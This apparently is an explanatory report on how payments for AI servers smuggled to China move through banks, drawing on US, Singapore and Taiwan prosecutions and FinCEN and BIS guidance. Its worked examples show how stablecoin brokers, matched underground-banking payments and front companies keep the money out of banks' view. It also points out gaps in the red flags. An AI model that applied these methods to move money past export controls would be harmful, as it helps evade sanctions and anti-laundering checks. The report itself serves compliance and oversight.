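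Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). In an order STL.News describes, Lui emailed a co-conspirator in January 2024 that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 restricted servers. He attached a form in which the company acknowledged that US rules barred it from sending them to certain destinations. Lui then ordered 27 of the servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.614 million. They went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a later email to a Malaysian official allegedly confirmed that they had gone on to a buyer in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*.

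Earthmade itself was an ordinary customer for a bank. The trade magazine CRN and Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, both call it a "solution provider", meaning a company that sells and installs computer systems for others. Such companies buy servers from manufacturers and resell them, so Earthmade's outgoing payments would have matched its trade.

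The incoming payments were less ordinary. A shipping company normally collects money for moving goods and doesn't buy them. It may sometimes pay a supplier as a customer's purchasing agent, but then it should be able to name the customer. With $176 million involved, it would have been worth asking Earthmade who that customer was, and its bank could have done so without knowing anything about chips if the payers' names included "shipping" or "logistics".

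Press reports on the indictment do not identify who gave the shipping companies the money or account for the rest of the $300 million. The $176 million covers only ten months, while the alleged scheme ran through 2023 and 2024. The money-laundering count presumably rests on these transfers from abroad, as in Florida, but that is an inference from the sums prosecutors chose to publish.

### One buyer, $2.5 billion

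The New York case involves by far the largest purchases. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang, who managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for that company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

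The company bought $2.5 billion of servers in total, and the smaller figure covers those that prosecutors say went to China in roughly three weeks. Prosecutors call the whole arrangement a scheme to divert, but they do not say that every server went to China.

The prosecutions show almost nothing about payment. The money for the $2.5 billion passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors usually include a statement like that to show that a Manhattan court can hear the case, and it would be true of any dollar payment that passes through a correspondent bank in New York. They have not said publicly who funded the Southeast Asian company. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*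 places the company in Thailand and reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

From the seller's side, these payments had none of the warning signs described so far. One company ordered the servers, paid for them and took delivery, and it had executives and a warehouse. The manufacturer's compliance staff had paperwork naming that company as the end user, which prosecutors say was false. A correspondent bank in New York reviewing the payments would have seen a large foreign technology buyer paying a large American technology seller.

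The buyer's own bank, probably somewhere in Southeast Asia, could have learned more. Spread evenly over two years, $2.5 billion is over $100 million a month. A company that spends that much on servers for its own use needs buildings, a lot of electricity and customers who rent the computing. A lender would routinely ask about each of these. If there were no loans, and the money arrived from other companies shortly before each payment, the bank had good reason to ask who those companies were.

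Sun has pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, but not money laundering, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November 2026 and reports that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so more about the payments may come out. Two of his accounts at Taishin Bank in Taiwan are frozen. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

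### A $20 million deposit

The Georgia case is the only one in which the sale failed. Prosecutors charged Stanley Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, on behalf of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained controlled chips. In January 2024 English transferred more than $20 million to the seller, about 12 percent of the price.

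Prosecutors allege that English, an American in Atlanta, sent this $20 million for a Thai company's order. They do not say whose account it came from, which country the account was in, how English got the money, or whether the seller returned it. If it came from an account in English's own name, his bank and the seller's bank both handled a payment from someone who was not the buyer.

The seller noticed the problem when English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email discussion of the compliance review. It replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai company on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Both firms, Nvidia and Super Micro, tipped off law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal. By then the deposit had cleared without trouble, and it was the compliance paperwork that stopped the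 sale. All three men are charged with conspiracy over smuggling and export controls, but not with money laundering, and all are presumed innocent.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore treats the same trade as fraud. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines, in transactions that press reports put at about $390 million. On 13 November 2026 its Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating Super Micro over possible false declarations in server purchases, and complained of limited cooperation. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reported that the company says it has been responsive. If the offence is lying to the supplier, prosecutors have to prove what the buyers declared, but not where the money came from. Singapore has published very little about the source of the money.

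In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China. EconoTimes dates the indictment to 24 August 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* places it in September. Neither report includes a price, a payer or a bank. The frozen Taishin accounts belong to Sun from the New York case.

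### The cases compared

| Case | Who paid | Sums | Money charges or forfeiture | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Wires from China; Janford paid a US distributor | Over $3.89m from China; $2m to the distributor | Laundering conspiracy for all four, plus nine counts for Ho and seven for Raymond; forfeiture of 50 H200s sought | Allegations |
| ALX Solutions, California | Hong Kong and Chinese companies, not the consignees | $1m from one Chinese company; total unpublished | None announced | Charged August 2025; a June 2026 sentence is probably in this case |
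| Hao Global, Texas | Companies in China, Hong Kong, Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia | Over $50m received; $53m paid; $160.8m ordered | No laundering count announced | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty |
| Yuan and Gong, same investigation | An unnamed US company, to recover detained chips | $1m | No laundering count announced | Not guilty pleas |
| Earthmade, California | Two Malaysian shipping companies | Over $176m received; over $300m in servers | Laundering conspiracy | Lui indicted |
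| Super Micro servers, New York | A Southeast Asian company; its funding unpublished | About $2.5b bought; at least $510m diverted | No laundering count; two accounts frozen | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | English, for a Thai company | Over $20m paid of about $170m | None announced | Allegations |
| Singapore | Unpublished | About $390m in transactions | Fraud charges | Charges from 2025; wider investigation open |
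| Taiwan | Unpublished | 130 servers, no price | None reported | Nine indicted |

If the Texas prosecutions are counted as one case, money came directly from China or Hong Kong in three of the six US cases. These were Janford, ALX and Hao Global, which received only part of its funds this way. The direct transfers with a published figure total just over $6 million. This is a minimum, because ALX received "numerous" payments and some of Hao Global's senders were in mainland China. The three direct cases are still smaller than the two in which a Southeast Asian company paid.

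A genuine-looking business paid in two of the six cases, Earthmade and the New York case. Georgia would have been a third if English had paid through the Thai company. Six cases are too few to show that larger schemes use better intermediaries. Investigators may also find direct payments more easily, so schemes with good intermediaries may be underrepresented among the cases that reach court.

The sums in the table measure different things, so adding them up gives a misleading total. The total in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) matches the sum of the $3.89 million wired to the Janford group, the $160 million of chips that Hsu exported or tried to export, the $510 million diverted in New York and Earthmade's $300 million. The first amount is money received, while the others are values of goods, and chips worth about two thirds of Hsu's $160 million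 never reached China.

The prices show no clear sign of overpayment, one of the agencies' red flags. Hao Global agreed to about $22,900 a chip and Lui to $282,000 a server. The Georgia order works out at about $227,000 a server, although a fifth of those servers had no controlled chip. None of these prices looks inflated for the equipment at the time. The sellers in all three cases were apparently mainstream suppliers who had been misled about the destination, so there was no reason to pay them extra to keep quiet.

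The buyers' nationality is more useful to a bank. Janford, ALX, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies. Hao Global had its accounts in the United States, and the others very probably did too. In the Kuala Lumpur example, by contrast, the bank that knew the front best was Malaysian. In the four American cases, the sellers' banks probably saw mostly domestic payments that involved no transshipment point, and the foreign money arrived one step earlier, at the buyers' own banks, which had to know their customers and report suspicions to FinCEN.

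## Are purchases settled in cryptocurrency or through underground banking?

Where court papers in the chip prosecutions show how the money moved, it was by bank transfer. None of the published accounts mentions a payment in cryptocurrency or describes underground banking, which moves value between countries by matching payments within each one, with no transfer across the border.

Prosecutors have not said who funded the foreign payers in the New York and Earthmade cases. Some of that money could have started as cryptocurrency, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Prosecutors and the Treasury have documented cryptocurrency payments mainly for Russian and Iranian customers.

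### Why a Chinese buyer might avoid its own bank

China limits how much money people and companies can move abroad. An individual can normally buy foreign currency worth up to $50,000 a year. A company can pay a foreign supplier what it owes, but its bank will ask for documents such as the contract, invoice and customs record for the goods.

Smuggled servers may not have a customs record that matches their price. In the invented order of 40 servers, the buyer owes $12 million for goods that someone declared in Hong Kong as computer parts worth $2.4 million. If the servers enter mainland China at the same declared value, the buyer can show its bank import papers for only a fifth of the price and would need another way to pay the remaining $9.6 million.

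Many chip buyers don't need to get money past China's capital controls. A large technology company usually has subsidiaries and dollars outside the mainland, and Hong Kong has no comparable controls. Some smaller buyers also seem to have moved money out through ordinary banks. The Janford group, for example, allegedly received $3.89 million in wires from China, though the explanation the senders gave their banks isn't public.

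The limits create much more demand from people who have nothing to do with chips, such as families who want to buy a flat in Vancouver or move their savings out of China. Brokers serve them with stablecoins and underground banking, although China prohibits both businesses. A chip buyer could use the same brokers.

### Paying through a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. The largest is Tether, or USDT. Users hold the tokens at an address, a string of characters on a public ledger called a blockchain, and control them with a secret key. Anyone can create an address without giving a name.

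Suppose the buyer in Shenzhen owes a Californian dealer $3 million for ten servers. The buyer pays yuan into the Chinese account of a broker who holds USDT. The broker sends about 3 million tokens to a payment company outside China, which sells them for dollars at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange sends the dollars to the company's bank account, and the company pays the dealer by ordinary bank transfer, quoting the invoice number.

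The buyer's Chinese bank sees only yuan moving between two domestic accounts, and no bank handles the tokens. The money returns to the banking system when the exchange pays the payment company, whose bank then sees about the same sum go to a server dealer.

The payment company's bank has the best chance of noticing something, but a lawful payment company's account shows the same pattern. Importers in countries short of dollars use such companies to pay foreign suppliers. The bank can ask who the customer behind a payment is, but it has to rely on the payment company's answer. The dealer's bank sees a transfer from a company whose business is paying other people's bills, so it has less reason to question why the payer is not the buyer.

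A dealer could also accept the tokens itself. It would then have to sell at least some of them to pay its suppliers and staff, and its bank would see large sums arriving from an exchange instead of from customers. That change would be unusual for an ordinary server dealer, and the bank could easily ask about it.

### Matching yuan with dollars

The Hong Kong trader that paid $8.4 million in the invented order can illustrate underground banking. Suppose it sells kitchenware abroad, collecting dollars in Hong Kong but owing yuan to factories in Guangdong. The buyer in Shenzhen has yuan but owes dollars. A broker who knows both arranges for the buyer to pay the factories yuan worth $8.4 million and for the trader to pay the Californian dealer $8.4 million. This settles both debts without any money crossing the Chinese border.

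A broker with accounts in both places can take yuan from some customers and dollars from others and settle any imbalance later, so brokers rarely need to find two customers with equal and opposite needs.

The factories' bank sees a Chinese company pay for kitchenware it never ordered, while the trader's bank in Hong Kong sees a kitchenware wholesaler pay for servers. The trader's account may also show many sales but few payments to factories, because someone else is paying them. Any of these could lead a bank to ask questions, but the trader might have a mainland subsidiary that pays its factories, and it might have started selling servers.

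The dealer's bank receives an ordinary dollar transfer from Hong Kong, as it would if the trader were a distributor or a finance company.

### The Chinese networks in FinCEN's reports

The largest body of US evidence on matched payments concerns drug money. It comes from the same FinCEN analysis in which few bank reports cited trade-based money laundering. That analysis, published in August 2025 with an advisory on Chinese money laundering networks, covers 137,153 reports for 2020 to 2024, totaling about $312 billion. FinCEN considers these networks professional launderers who "play a vital role in laundering the cartels' drug proceeds" (advisory quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

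A Mexican cartel that sells drugs in the United States collects dollars in cash there but wants pesos at home. An underground banking network takes the cash and arranges for the cartel to receive pesos in Mexico. It then sells the dollars to Chinese customers who want money in America and pay in yuan inside China. The network can use the yuan to buy Chinese goods for export to Mexico, where they are sold for pesos. Because China limits how much money people can move abroad, these customers value the dollars enough that the network can charge the cartel very little.

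Some networks replace part of this chain with cryptocurrency. According to Payment Expert's *US watchdog warns on Chinese cartel cash in payments* (2025), FinCEN described people depositing cash at a bank or money transfer business, quickly buying cryptocurrency, and almost immediately selling or transferring it to give a third party the dollars it needs. In the other direction, someone receives cryptocurrency from a broker, quickly converts it and sends the proceeds to electronics or luxury-goods merchants.

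That last pattern resembles a chip purchase, but "electronics" also covers phones and laptops, which a launderer can buy in small lots with money that arrived as cash and resell easily. AI servers are too expensive for that, and a dealer would expect one large transfer from a company. FinCEN's warning signs are also mostly about individuals, so a bank could follow them closely and still miss a front company. ABA Banking Journal mentions, for example, customers whose Chinese passport and visa carry the same photograph despite being issued years apart, and customers with low-paid jobs and unexplained wealth.

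The $312 billion is the total of what banks found suspicious, and two banks may report the same funds, so it can't be used to estimate chip payments, or even laundered money. It does suggest that a network that can deliver dollars in America for yuan paid in China would not be hard to find.

### Evita's Manhattan accounts

The clearest case of stablecoins being used to pay for American electronics involves Iurii Gugnin, a Russian citizen living in New York who ran two payment companies, Evita Investments and Evita Pay. Prosecutors unsealed a 22-count indictment against him in June 2025.

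According to the Justice Department's *Founder of Cryptocurrency Payment Company Charged with Evading Sanctions and Export Controls*, foreign customers, many with money in sanctioned Russian banks, sent Gugnin cryptocurrency. He allegedly moved it through several wallets and accounts, converted it into dollars or other currencies, and made payments for the customers from bank accounts in Manhattan. About $530 million moved through the US financial system this way between June 2023 and January 2025, and he received most of it in USDT. Evita's transactions totaled nearly $2 billion according to the indictment, as reported in the law firm Willkie's *Russian owner of U.S.-based cryptocurrency companies indicted for money laundering* (2025).

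When the banks asked about Russia, Gugnin allegedly told them repeatedly that Evita had no business there. He also allegedly removed Russian customers' names and addresses from invoices by digitally "whiting out" the details. Evita Pay had a Florida money transmitter's licence, which prosecutors say he got by lying to the state. A bank checking Evita's papers would have found a licensed company with invoices to support its payments. The suppliers may have had unaltered copies of those invoices, but a bank has no routine way to compare the two versions.

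The purchases included an export-controlled server designed by an American technology company, though the Justice Department does not say that it contained AI chips. Gugnin also allegedly paid for parts on behalf of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company (Muravskyi, 2025, *US arrests Russian entrepreneur for restricted technology purchases*).

Gugnin pleaded guilty in April 2026 to four counts: conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to defraud the United States, conspiracy to launder money, and a sanctions violation. The Justice Department's *Superseding Information* (2026), which sets out those counts, is much narrower than the indictment. It describes a false answer about Russia on a bank-style sanctions questionnaire in December 2023, and a Russian co-conspirator's order in July 2024 for about 45 controlled parts (a development board and two types of radio frequency switch). The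 sanctions count concerns one transfer of 515,000 roubles, then worth less than $10,000. The $530 million, the server and the altered invoices do not appear in the superseding information, so they remain allegations.

The judge accepted the plea on 30 April and provisionally set sentencing for 6 August, according to the docket in *USA v. Gugnin* (U.S. District Court, Eastern District of New York, 2026). Gugnin also agreed to a forfeiture judgment of $1,261,500, according to Willkie's *Russian founder of two cryptocurrency companies agrees to forfeit* (2026). That is about 0.2 percent of the $530 million, so it may be closer to what he earned than to what he moved.

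### Orekhov's oil and electronics

In October 2022 prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against Yury Orekhov, part owner of a trading company in Hamburg. They accused him of buying American electronics, including semiconductors, for Russian military suppliers and of smuggling Venezuelan oil. The Justice Department's *Five Russian Nationals and Two Oil Traders Charged in Global Sanctions Evasion* (2022) mentions cryptocurrency transfers worth millions of dollars, but these may not have paid for the electronics.

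The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2022) links the cryptocurrency payments to oil deals. In December 2021, for example, an oil broker sent Orekhov four wallet addresses and asked for a total of $4.04 million. Orekhov had told him that USDT was "quicker than telegraphic transfer". The indictment also details electronics purchases made through a Malaysian front company, down to nine memory devices for $26,307, but does not describe any payment for them in cryptocurrency.

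Even the oil deals relied heavily on banks. For one cargo in early 2022, Orekhov and a partner allegedly paid about $32.9 million, of which about $24 million passed through the US financial system. The transfers went from companies in the United Arab Emirates to companies in Australia and Hong Kong. After a payment by one of Orekhov's Emirati companies was turned down, he and a broker allegedly made up an invoice for the same amount from another of his companies, and that payment went through. A bank that saw both attempts could have noticed that the amount and the owner were the same.

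Orekhov also discussed a form of matched payment, in which his company would pay into an account in Panama and the bank would hand over cash in Caracas the same day. All of this comes from the indictment and remains an allegation.

### A7 and its paying agents

A much larger system, the A7 Network, has since developed. According to National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network*, the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and the Russian state-owned bank Promsvyazbank created it to evade sanctions imposed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Its users have included Iran's central bank, North Korea and ransomware gangs.

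According to FinCEN, a customer who wants to pay a foreign supplier through A7 gives the network the supplier's details and the trade documents. The network settles with the customer on its own internal books and can handle both ordinary currency and digital assets. It then picks one of the companies it controls outside the United States, which FinCEN calls "Sub-Agents", to appear as the payer in the transaction documents. That company pays the supplier through SWIFT and correspondent banks.

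For the customer, this works much like underground banking, since the customer never sends money to the supplier. The supplier still receives a bank transfer. A7 also avoids one of the best warning signs in earlier cases, a payment from a company that the paperwork doesn't mention. If the documents name the Sub-Agent, a bank that checks them against the payment will find that they match. To detect the arrangement, the bank would have to ask what the Sub-Agent does with the goods, or know that A7 controls it.

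On 1 October 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would bar US financial institutions from sending funds in transactions involving Sub-Agents. It also issued an alert to help banks recognise them, and the Treasury's sanctions office sanctioned the network, as *Treasury Targets A7 Network Shadow Banking Ring Used by Iran* (2026) reported. The comment period ended on 4 November.

In May, FinCEN (2026) issued another alert about Iran, describing how the Revolutionary Guard launders digital-asset proceeds through shell companies and financial facilitators. The Treasury's case against A7 also concerns sanctions on Iran and Russia. A Chinese chip buyer could in principle use a similar service, but most Chinese companies can still reach the dollar system through their own banks, so they have much less reason to pay for one.

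### What blockchain tracing can find

Token transfers leave a more public record than bank transfers. Anyone can read the ledger, which shows the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every USDT transfer, but not names. Tracing firms identify the parties by working out which addresses one party controls, and by labelling the addresses of exchanges and known criminals using court papers, test payments and similar evidence.

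In the $3 million example, an investigator who knew the payment company's wallet address could trace the tokens forward to the exchange and back to the broker. The exchange could give the investigator the payment company's name and bank account under a court order, and the bank's records would then lead to the dealer in California.

Investigators can use the ledger to trace the money only as far back as the broker, because the buyer paid the broker in yuan through a Chinese bank. The broker may know who the buyer is, and so may the payment company if it asked. US investigators would have trouble getting records from a broker in Shenzhen.

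An outsider tracing payments on a blockchain usually can't match a customer's deposit at an exchange with a later withdrawal, because the exchange pools its customers' tokens and records their trades in its own books. The blockchain also doesn't show what a payment bought. An underground banking deal that uses only yuan and dollars leaves no blockchain record.

*From Moscow to Manhattan*, an article on Evita by the tracing firm TRM Labs, cites prosecutors as saying that Evita served sanctioned Russian banks and technology firms. Establishing those links required knowing who Evita's customers were, which the ledger alone could not have shown. Tracing can still help recover money. In October 2025 the government seized about $229,000 in USDT from two wallets in the Gugnin case, less than 0.05% of the $530 million.

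US agencies have proposed new duties for stablecoin issuers under the 2025 GENIUS Act. Issuers would have to be able to freeze tokens, and would have to report suspicious transactions in the "primary market", where they sell tokens to their own customers and buy them back, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). A later proposal would require issuers to check the identity of only those direct customers, because the agencies thought it unfeasible to require checks on everyone who holds the tokens (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). An issuer would therefore not have to identify a broker who bought tokens from another holder and passed them on to a payment company.

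FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The lower threshold would not have affected server purchases, which are far above the existing $3,000 threshold. The cryptocurrency provision might have affected them if a US exchange or payment company had handled the tokens.

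## What have FinCEN and BIS told banks to look for?

FinCEN and BIS have written jointly to banks three times. Their June 2022 alert and its May 2023 supplement concern Russia and Belarus. Their November 2023 notice covers the rest of the world, so it is the one that applies to AI chips bound for China. All three list red flags and ask banks to include a key term in their suspicious activity reports (SARs) so that investigators can find reports on the same subject.

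The documents create no new legal duty, since banks already had to report transactions when they had reason to suspect export-control evasion. But a bank that has received a list of warning signs will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect a payment matching several of them.

### The Russia alerts

The June 2022 alert, issued four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, listed goods that Russian and Belarusian military users were likely to want, including aircraft parts, cameras, sonar, oil field equipment, integrated circuits and chipmaking machines. Its list of common transshipment points included China, Singapore and Taiwan, but not Malaysia or Thailand, which later appeared in several chip prosecutions.

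The alert listed 22 red flags, according to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a summary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. One was a large purchase from an electronic parts supplier, perhaps with a business credit card, especially if the buyer was also paying shipping companies. The flag applied even to EAR99 goods, which are ordinary items that BIS regulates but that need no licence for most destinations.

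*New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions*, from the law firm Steptoe, points out that a bank can therefore have something to report even if the payment it is handling breaks no export rule. This applies to chips too. Hao Global's purchases inside the United States needed no licence, but they were the start of an illegal export.

The agencies' May 2023 alert focused on the parts Russia most needed for its weapons. BIS identified nine HS codes, four for integrated circuits and the rest for goods such as capacitors and radio navigation equipment. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, goods under these codes should prompt extra checks on the customer and the transaction, and the alert adds nine new red flags. One is a series of smaller payments from one foreign account to several similar suppliers. The key term, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, stayed the same.

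The supplement asked banks to look more closely at importers that were founded after 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and traded in goods under the nine codes. It also flagged older companies that began buying such goods after that date or suddenly bought many more.

The test suited the Russian case well. Few companies in Central Asia had a lawful reason to start importing far more capacitors in the spring of 2022, so a sudden increase was suspicious. A bank could apply part of the test using its own records, which show when a customer was founded and when it began paying electronics suppliers, but it would usually not know the HS codes.

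The nine codes are of little use for finding AI chips. A bare AI processor falls under the same code as the controller in a washing machine, and customs authorities normally classify a complete server as a computer, under a code that isn't among the nine.

### The worldwide notice

In a November 2023 notice, FinCEN and BIS extended the request to evasion on behalf of "other nation-state adversaries and illicit actors globally", saying that the Russia alerts had succeeded in generating reports. The notice names no country of concern besides Russia, so banks have to learn from other sources that China is the main hidden destination for AI chips. It refers banks to BIS's country guidance to identify transshipment points.

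The notice addresses AI chips most directly in a section on the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a group of Commerce and Justice Department investigators formed in February 2023 to keep advanced US technology from hostile states. The section lists technologies that banks should look for in descriptions of goods, including AI chips under advanced semiconductors and graphics processors (GPUs) under supercomputer hardware. The other categories include quantum technology, hypersonics and military bioscience.

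The notice gives no model names or performance limits. A payment memo reading "GPU" could refer to gaming cards, most of which need no licence, or to H100s.

The notice lists 13 red flags. The table below starts with the five about payment, followed by six about the parties and two about the goods.

| Red flag in the November 2023 notice | Concerns | What a bank needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
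| Letter of credit with goods consigned to the issuing bank, and no end user on the invoice | Payment | The letter of credit documents |
| Open-account payment involving a known transshipment point, or a memo naming a controlled technology | Payment | The payment message |
| Customer significantly overpaying | Payment | The invoice and the market price |
| Last-minute change of payment route away from a country of concern | Payment | A record of the earlier plan |
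| Payment from a company at a potential transshipment point, or an odd shipping route | Payment | The payment message; for the route, shipping documents |
| Little or no web presence | Parties | A web search |
| Customer lacks or withholds details of end users, end use or ownership | Parties | An answer, or a refusal, from the customer |
| Phone number's country code does not match the destination | Parties | The phone number and the destination |
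| Name or address similar to a listed party's | Parties | The payment message and the official lists |
| Supposedly civilian end user at a military address | Parties | The end user's name and address |
| Shared address or ownership with a party on the Entity List or the main US sanctions list | Parties | Addresses and ownership records |
| Consignee appears to be a mail centre, trading company or logistics company | Goods | Shipping documents |
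| Goods do not fit the buyer's line of business | Goods | A description of the goods and of the buyer |

A correspondent bank that has only the payment message can check three of these directly: the two about transshipment points and the one about names on official lists. With some searching it can also find out whether a company has a website and whether it shares an address with a listed party. For most of the others, it would have to ask the bank that sent the payment.

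The three flags that are easiest to check are weak evidence. Two depend mainly on the payer's country, and the third, the list check, catches a front company only if it resembles a company the government already knows about.

Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings* (2023), a law-firm commentary, concluded that many customers in international trade should now face some extra checks. That may be a fair reading of the notice, but a large bank has thousands of such customers, and FinCEN and BIS let each bank decide which ones to examine based on its own risk assessment.

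The November 2023 notice also asks banks to keep using the red flags in the two Russia alerts. This matters for chips because only the June 2022 alert lists an unrelated payer, a company that is neither buyer nor user, as a red flag. The closest flag in the notice concerns the country a payment comes from and doesn't mention whether the payer had any part in the sale.

### Filing a report with a key term

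A US bank files a SAR electronically, generally within 30 days of noticing the suspicious facts. If the bank suspects export-control evasion unrelated to Russia, FinCEN and BIS ask it to write FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT in field 2, which is for notes to FinCEN, and in the narrative, where it explains what happened. They also ask the bank to check box 38(z), "Other Suspicious Activity", and write "Export Evasion" beside it.

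If the bank knows what the product was, it adds an industry code in field 45(z). It can record in field 46 how the customer paid. The agencies also want the narrative to contain everything the bank has on the accounts, owners, shipping companies and other banks involved, along with any trade documents.

In the invented order of 40 servers, a Malaysian front paid a $3.6 million deposit and a Hong Kong trader paid the other $8.4 million. If the dealer's bank became suspicious and filed a report, it could name both payers and their banks and give the amounts, dates and invoice number. If the bank asked the dealer for the invoice, it could add the server model and delivery address. A report with the same key term but a narrative of only "payments from Asia inconsistent with expected activity" would give an investigator far less to work with.

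Banks that notice the same activity may file one joint report. The dealer's bank and a New York correspondent could do this, combining what each knew. The Malaysian bank could not join them, because it reports to the Malaysian authorities.

Hong Kong traders have forwarded electronics to both Russia and mainland China, so a bank that sees a payment from one of them may not know where the goods are going. If a bank suspects a link to Russia but is unsure, the agencies ask it to consider using both key terms. An investigator who wants every report on chips therefore has to search for more than one key term.

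FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT covers chips, hypersonics and any other controlled goods, and the industry code for semiconductor manufacturing includes both cheap memory and AI processors. To find reports about chips, investigators can search the narratives for words such as "Nvidia" or "GPU", but this works only if the bank knew what the payment was for and wrote it down.

Businesses outside the financial sector can also use the key term on Form 8300, which they file to report cash payments above $10,000. Server dealers take payment by bank transfer, so they would rarely need to file one. Banks and dealers can also send BIS a tip through its website, by email or by telephone.

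### What BIS tells chip sellers

The most detailed official guidance on diverted AI chips is for the companies that sell them. In May 2025, BIS published 11 red flags for exporters. Two of them closely follow the date test from the Russia supplement, but use the start of the chip controls in October 2022 instead of the invasion. They warn sellers about customers who had made no purchases before that date and customers who had received many more chips since.

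Such an increase is a weaker warning sign for chips than it was for Russian weapons parts, because lawful demand for AI chips rose almost everywhere after 2022.

Several other flags resemble those in the notice to banks, such as a customer with almost no online presence, an address close to a listed party's, or a freight forwarder named as consignee. BIS also warned about differences between the English and non-English versions of a company's website, and about end users whose address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.

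Some of the flags are specific to chips. One is that the seller can't find out whether the customer's ultimate parent is in China. Another is that the data centre can't confirm it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the machines. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 40 servers in the invented order would need about 0.4 megawatts before cooling. An ordinary warehouse near Kuala Lumpur probably couldn't supply that, and a seller who asked for the installation address and the power contract would have a good chance of finding out.

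BIS recommends that sellers get a written statement from the data centre and, ideally, visit it or rely on an independent auditor. It suggests extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, because they could train large AI models for Chinese companies. Even a data centre holding all 750 servers in the Georgia case would have been smaller than that. The question about electricity and cooling applies to data centres of any size.

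None of the 11 flags covers the payer. One covers the purchaser's address, but a purchaser in Malaysia can place the order while a Hong Kong trader pays for it.

### What falls between the two sets of guidance

The clearest omission is in BIS's chip guidance, which doesn't warn sellers about payments from unrelated companies. The June 2022 alert warns banks about these payments, but banks can seldom tell that the payer is unrelated, while sellers can. Better guidance would not have helped in the ALX case, where the payers and the recipients were different companies, because prosecutors accuse the exporter itself, but it could have helped an honest dealer with a similar customer.

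The 13 flags for banks in the export-control notice also don't cover whether a customer received the purchase price from someone else just before paying the supplier. General money-laundering rules cover this, and banks' monitoring software often looks for money that passes quickly through an account.

Banks also get no advice about data centres. A company that runs 40 AI servers has to pay for space and electricity, and those payments normally leave its bank account every month. If a customer bought $12 million of servers six months ago and has paid no rent to a data hall since, its bank has reason to ask where the servers are. The customer may have a good answer, for example that another company in its group pays the bills, or that it is a distributor and has already sold the servers.

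The US prosecutions suggest how well the existing flags would have worked. Janford Realtor, the Florida company that allegedly bought Nvidia chips, fits the flag for goods outside the buyer's line of business. Earthmade's Malaysian payers were shipping companies, so they fit the flag for logistics companies if they were also the consignees. In the New York case, by far the largest, the buyer paid for its own orders, so little apart from its location would have matched the November 2023 notice.

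### Newer alerts about Iran

FinCEN's recent alerts include some of the information missing from the export-control notice, but they concern Iran. In May 2026 FinCEN (2026) described how the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, sells oil abroad, launders the proceeds and buys weapons and equipment. Iranian banks have set up what FinCEN calls "rahbar" companies to handle their clients' foreign transactions. The rahbar companies use Iranian exchange houses to create front companies in other countries, and the front companies open bank accounts there. Money from oil sales can then pay for equipment without entering Iran.

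FinCEN found that likely shell companies with signs of Iranian activity moved about $5 billion in 2024. Most of it went to the United Arab Emirates from "non-resident" accounts, which banks in mainland China provide for companies registered elsewhere, in this case Hong Kong. A correspondent bank in New York can spot this in a payment message because the payer's address is in Hong Kong and its bank is in China, but many ordinary Hong Kong trading companies bank this way too.

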